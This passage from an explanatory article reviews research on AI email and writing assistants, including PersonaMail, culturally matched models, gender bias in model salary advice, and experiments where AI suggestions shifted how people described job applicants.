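3. The user can change the approach of one part, for example from a vague excuse to a full explanation, without rewriting the others.
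4. The tool saves the settings for similar recipients. It also saves the user's edits, with the user's reasons for them, and offers to repeat them in later emails.

Sixteen people aged 23 to 32 first wrote an email with Google's Gemini chatbot and Gmail, then three with PersonaMail, which ran on the same Gemini model. They rated PersonaMail's first drafts 5.81 out of 7 and Gemini's 4.31. They rated the emails they finished with PersonaMail 6.94 and the ones they finished with Gemini and Gmail 6.12.

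| Average time spent | Instructions | Revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Gmail | 6 min 2 s | 9 min 22 s | 15 min 24 s |
| PersonaMail, first email | 10 min 21 s | 7 min 30 s | 17 min 51 s |
| PersonaMail, later emails | 4 min 18 s | 4 min 37 s | 8 min 55 s |

The first email therefore took about 16% longer, and the time savings came with later emails. Everyone used Gemini first, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. The researchers also chose later emails that resembled the first, such as three refusals to people the writer knew well, so saved settings would help less in an ordinary inbox.

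These results show that personalization pleased users, but not whether it preserved their style, because the ratings came from the writers and nobody compared the finished emails with ones the same people had written without AI. In the experiment on political opinions, writers often preferred AI paragraphs that misrepresented them, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that a text represents them accurately. PersonaMail lets users describe the cultural context of an email, but Yao and colleagues say they have not tested whether this works across cultures.

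They also describe two risks. To learn how someone writes to a supervisor they fear, the tool has to store information about that fear, which a fraudster could exploit. A tool that learns from a person's habits may also strengthen bad ones, such as apologizing too much to senior colleagues. The researchers suggest occasionally prompting users to reconsider such habits. But Japanese employees writing without AI often apologized to superiors, so these prompts could bring back the norm that personalization was supposed to keep out. Just Not Sorry, the browser extension that flags "sorry" as weak, raises the same problem.

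Commercial tools mostly offer simpler controls. According to Yao and colleagues, MailMaestro, Friday Email and Wordtune have users choose from fixed tones such as "professional" or "friendly", and WriteMail offers styles named after public figures, including "Elon Musk (Innovative)". Seven of the eight people in their first study found preset tones too rigid or not expressive enough. These menus also don't specify which culture's norms apply, and a "professional" email could include several apologies in Tokyo but none in Chicago. Google goes further by promising to match the tone of a user's earlier emails, but this concerns personal style, and Google doesn't mention culture.

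### Matching the model to the writer's culture

Some governments and organizations have tried to change the model itself. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) mentions a Swedish version of GPT from AI Sweden and a Japanese government project to develop a counterpart to ChatGPT. It warns that few can afford this kind of work.

*AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people work better with a model from their own culture. It compared ChatGPT with ErnieBot, from the Chinese company Baidu. In the first study, two versions of each model answered multiple-choice questions from psychological scales, and their answers largely fitted the culture their training data came from. In the second, an experiment, people worked with a model on creative problems. When the model's culture matched the user's, solutions to local problems were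 more useful but no more novel. Matching did not make solutions to global problems more useful. A field study using reports from employees and their supervisors gave the same results.

Tan and colleagues attribute the benefit to "flow", a state of absorption in a task. Local knowledge could also explain it, since a Chinese model may have more information about Chinese customers, shops and regulations. That would fit the lack of benefit on global problems. The studies measured how good the solutions were, so they don't show whether people using a matched model kept more of their own way of writing.

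One objection to the first study is that questionnaires designed for people may not measure anything comparable in a model. *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs* (2025) makes this objection to a similar study. According to MIT Sloan, researchers in that study asked GPT and Baidu's ERNIE the same questions in English and Chinese. The objection applies less to the experiment and the field study, because they looked at people's work.

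A model's country of origin also does not reliably predict its defaults, as Sarvam-M showed. Researchers quoted by the University of Southern California's Dornsife college recommend training models on more material from other languages, regions and cultures. This remedy is untested, and one of the researchers says a system trained on narrow data is "very hard" to correct afterwards.

Users can do some matching themselves by switching languages. The MIT Sloan article *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly different* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which prompts in Chinese produced more relationship-focused answers and prompts in English produced more individualistic ones. But switching doesn't help people who have to write in English and still want to convey their own values, a group that *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment* mentions. The Indian participants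 who wrote with GPT-4o were in that position.

### Guessing a user's culture or asking

A tool could infer those writers' background from a name, a location or earlier messages, but a guess about someone's group can bring stereotypes with it. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) shows that a name can be enough to bias a model's advice. In one study, stating that a person was a man raised the salary that models said the person should request by an average of $2,408. In a second study, only the name indicated gender, and every model still recommended more for men, by between $1,594 and $15,915.

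The study concerns gender and salary advice, so it doesn't measure the effects of a writing tool guessing a user's culture. But a tool that uses the name "Lakshmi" as a sign that someone might celebrate Diwali would also treat it as a woman's name. Even a correct guess about nationality can mislead, since Lakshmi may come from southern India and celebrate Onam.

The usual reply is that users can choose for themselves, which avoids assigning them to a group. PersonaMail's users answer questions about the situation instead of the tool inferring it, and they can correct any answer in their own words. But answering the questions is part of why the first email took longer. An inline tool has little room for questions, and people won't think of changing a default unless they know it exists. A setting also can't supply knowledge the model lacks. When the user was identified as Indian, Sarvam-M suggested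 Indian dishes but kept describing them in clichés.

A tool could instead show two options, such as "Hi" and "Respected Sir", and let the writer pick without saying anything about themselves. Choosing would take more time and attention, since long lists of phrases slowed people down in the 2021 email experiment.

### Steering on purpose

The remedies so far try to reduce a tool's influence or adapt it to the user. That influence can also be used to pursue a chosen goal. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) had 672 Americans evaluate two applicants for a financial analyst job, Jennifer and John, whose résumés showed equal qualifications. Participants read the résumés, then wrote about 150 words on each applicant from memory. While writing, they could press a key to get phrases from GPT-4o.

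Suggestions about John were always neutral. For Jennifer, one group saw neutral phrases, a second saw stereotypically feminine phrases about warmth ("friendly and approachable"), and a third saw counter-stereotypical phrases about competence ("confident in financial analysis"). The tool matched the tone of the sentence, so someone criticizing Jennifer in the third group might see "takes charge too much". People accepted about three quarters of the suggestions, which supplied about 40% of their words. They then recommended a salary for each applicant.

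| Suggestions about Jennifer | Salary for Jennifer | Salary for John | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $64,132 | $65,116 | $984 |
| Warmth | $64,174 | $64,845 | $671 |
| Competence | $64,446 | $64,802 | $356 |

The gap was significant in the first two groups but not in the third, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the competence suggestions eliminated it. The numbers support a weaker claim. The researchers tested each gap separately and did not test whether the gaps differed from one another. Their statistics imply a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about $309 for the first gap and $327 for the third. The standard error of the difference between them is then:

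√(309² + 327²) ≈ $450

The gap shrank by $628, which is 1.4 times the standard error. A change usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, so the narrowing could be due to chance. Half of it came from John, whose average salary was $314 lower in the third group even though his suggestions were the same. If stereotypes caused the gap, the warmth suggestions should have widened it, but the gap was smaller with them.

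The suggestions had a much clearer effect on the writing itself. People who saw competence suggestions used more words about Jennifer's competence and fewer about her warmth. Hiring choices did not change significantly, with 45% choosing Jennifer with competence suggestions and 41% with neutral ones. But people liked Jennifer less with competence suggestions. In groups of about 220, 126 people who saw them would rather work with her than with John, compared with 149 who saw neutral ones. The researchers see this as a possible backlash against women who seem assertive.

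A second experiment, in *When Stereotypes GTG*, shows how far people resist such steering. Connor Baumler and Hal Daumé had 414 people continue seven short stories, most of them with three suggested words at a time. The suggestions followed gender stereotypes in some stories and went against them in others. The table shows the ratio of male to female characters in two of the stories.

| Character | No suggestions | Stereotypical suggestions | Counter-stereotypical suggestions |
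|---|---|---|---|
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |

Even when the tool always suggested a woman, people still wrote about men more often, because they overrode those suggestions more than they overrode suggestions of men. The stereotypical suggestions had no significant effect compared with writing alone. Many people were already writing about a male president, so the tool had little to change, just as a draft in an employee's own cultural style hardly changed their emails. A tool that suggested men and women equally often would probably have a smaller effect than one that always suggested women, so neutral suggestions would not make people's stories neutral.

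### Who should set the default

Liu and colleagues compare their tool to a nudge, a change that guides people without forbidding anything, such as setting an office printer to double-sided by default. They argue that it can help people act on values they already hold, but admit that the comparison is imperfect because the tool withholds suggestions that writers might have wanted. One of their solutions is to show neutral and counter-stereotypical phrases side by side. That might weaken the effect, because Baumler and Daumé speculate that counter-stereotypical suggestions would work even less well next to stereotypical ones, though they did not test this or consider neutral phrases.

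Most participants in the hiring experiment did not realize that the suggestions were meant to change how they described Jennifer. Liu and colleagues propose that real workplaces tell managers the tool may counteract stereotypes and let them turn it off, but they did not test this version. If the notice worked like the warnings about biased assistants, it would leave the effect mostly intact. That would suit an employer who wants fairer evaluations, but the notice would offer little protection to someone who disagrees with the tool's aims, for whom the ability to turn it off matters more.

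People who read the evaluation may also want to know whether AI was used. The University of Chicago reports that in a survey of 727 people by Jingchao Fang and Mina Lee, writers had nearly 80% lower odds than readers of considering disclosure of AI use necessary. If half of readers thought disclosure was necessary, about one in six writers would agree. Leaving the decision to writers would therefore lead to much less disclosure than readers want.

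Any tool that makes suggestions has a default, so a company can't avoid the question by refusing to steer. But the case for choosing the default deliberately is stronger for some tasks than others. Jennifer and John had equal qualifications, so equal pay is a standard outside the tool for judging its suggestions. There is no such standard for how many apologies belong in an email to a boss. An employer might reasonably set the default for hiring evaluations while leaving the style of ordinary emails to their senders.

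People who write about themselves also bear the consequences of the suggestions they accept. Jennifer lost some goodwill because other people accepted suggested wording about her. A woman who accepts similar suggestions for her own profile might seem more capable and less likable, and whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the job and on her. If designers build that trade into a tool by default, even for a good cause, they take away a choice that she has more reason to care about than they do.
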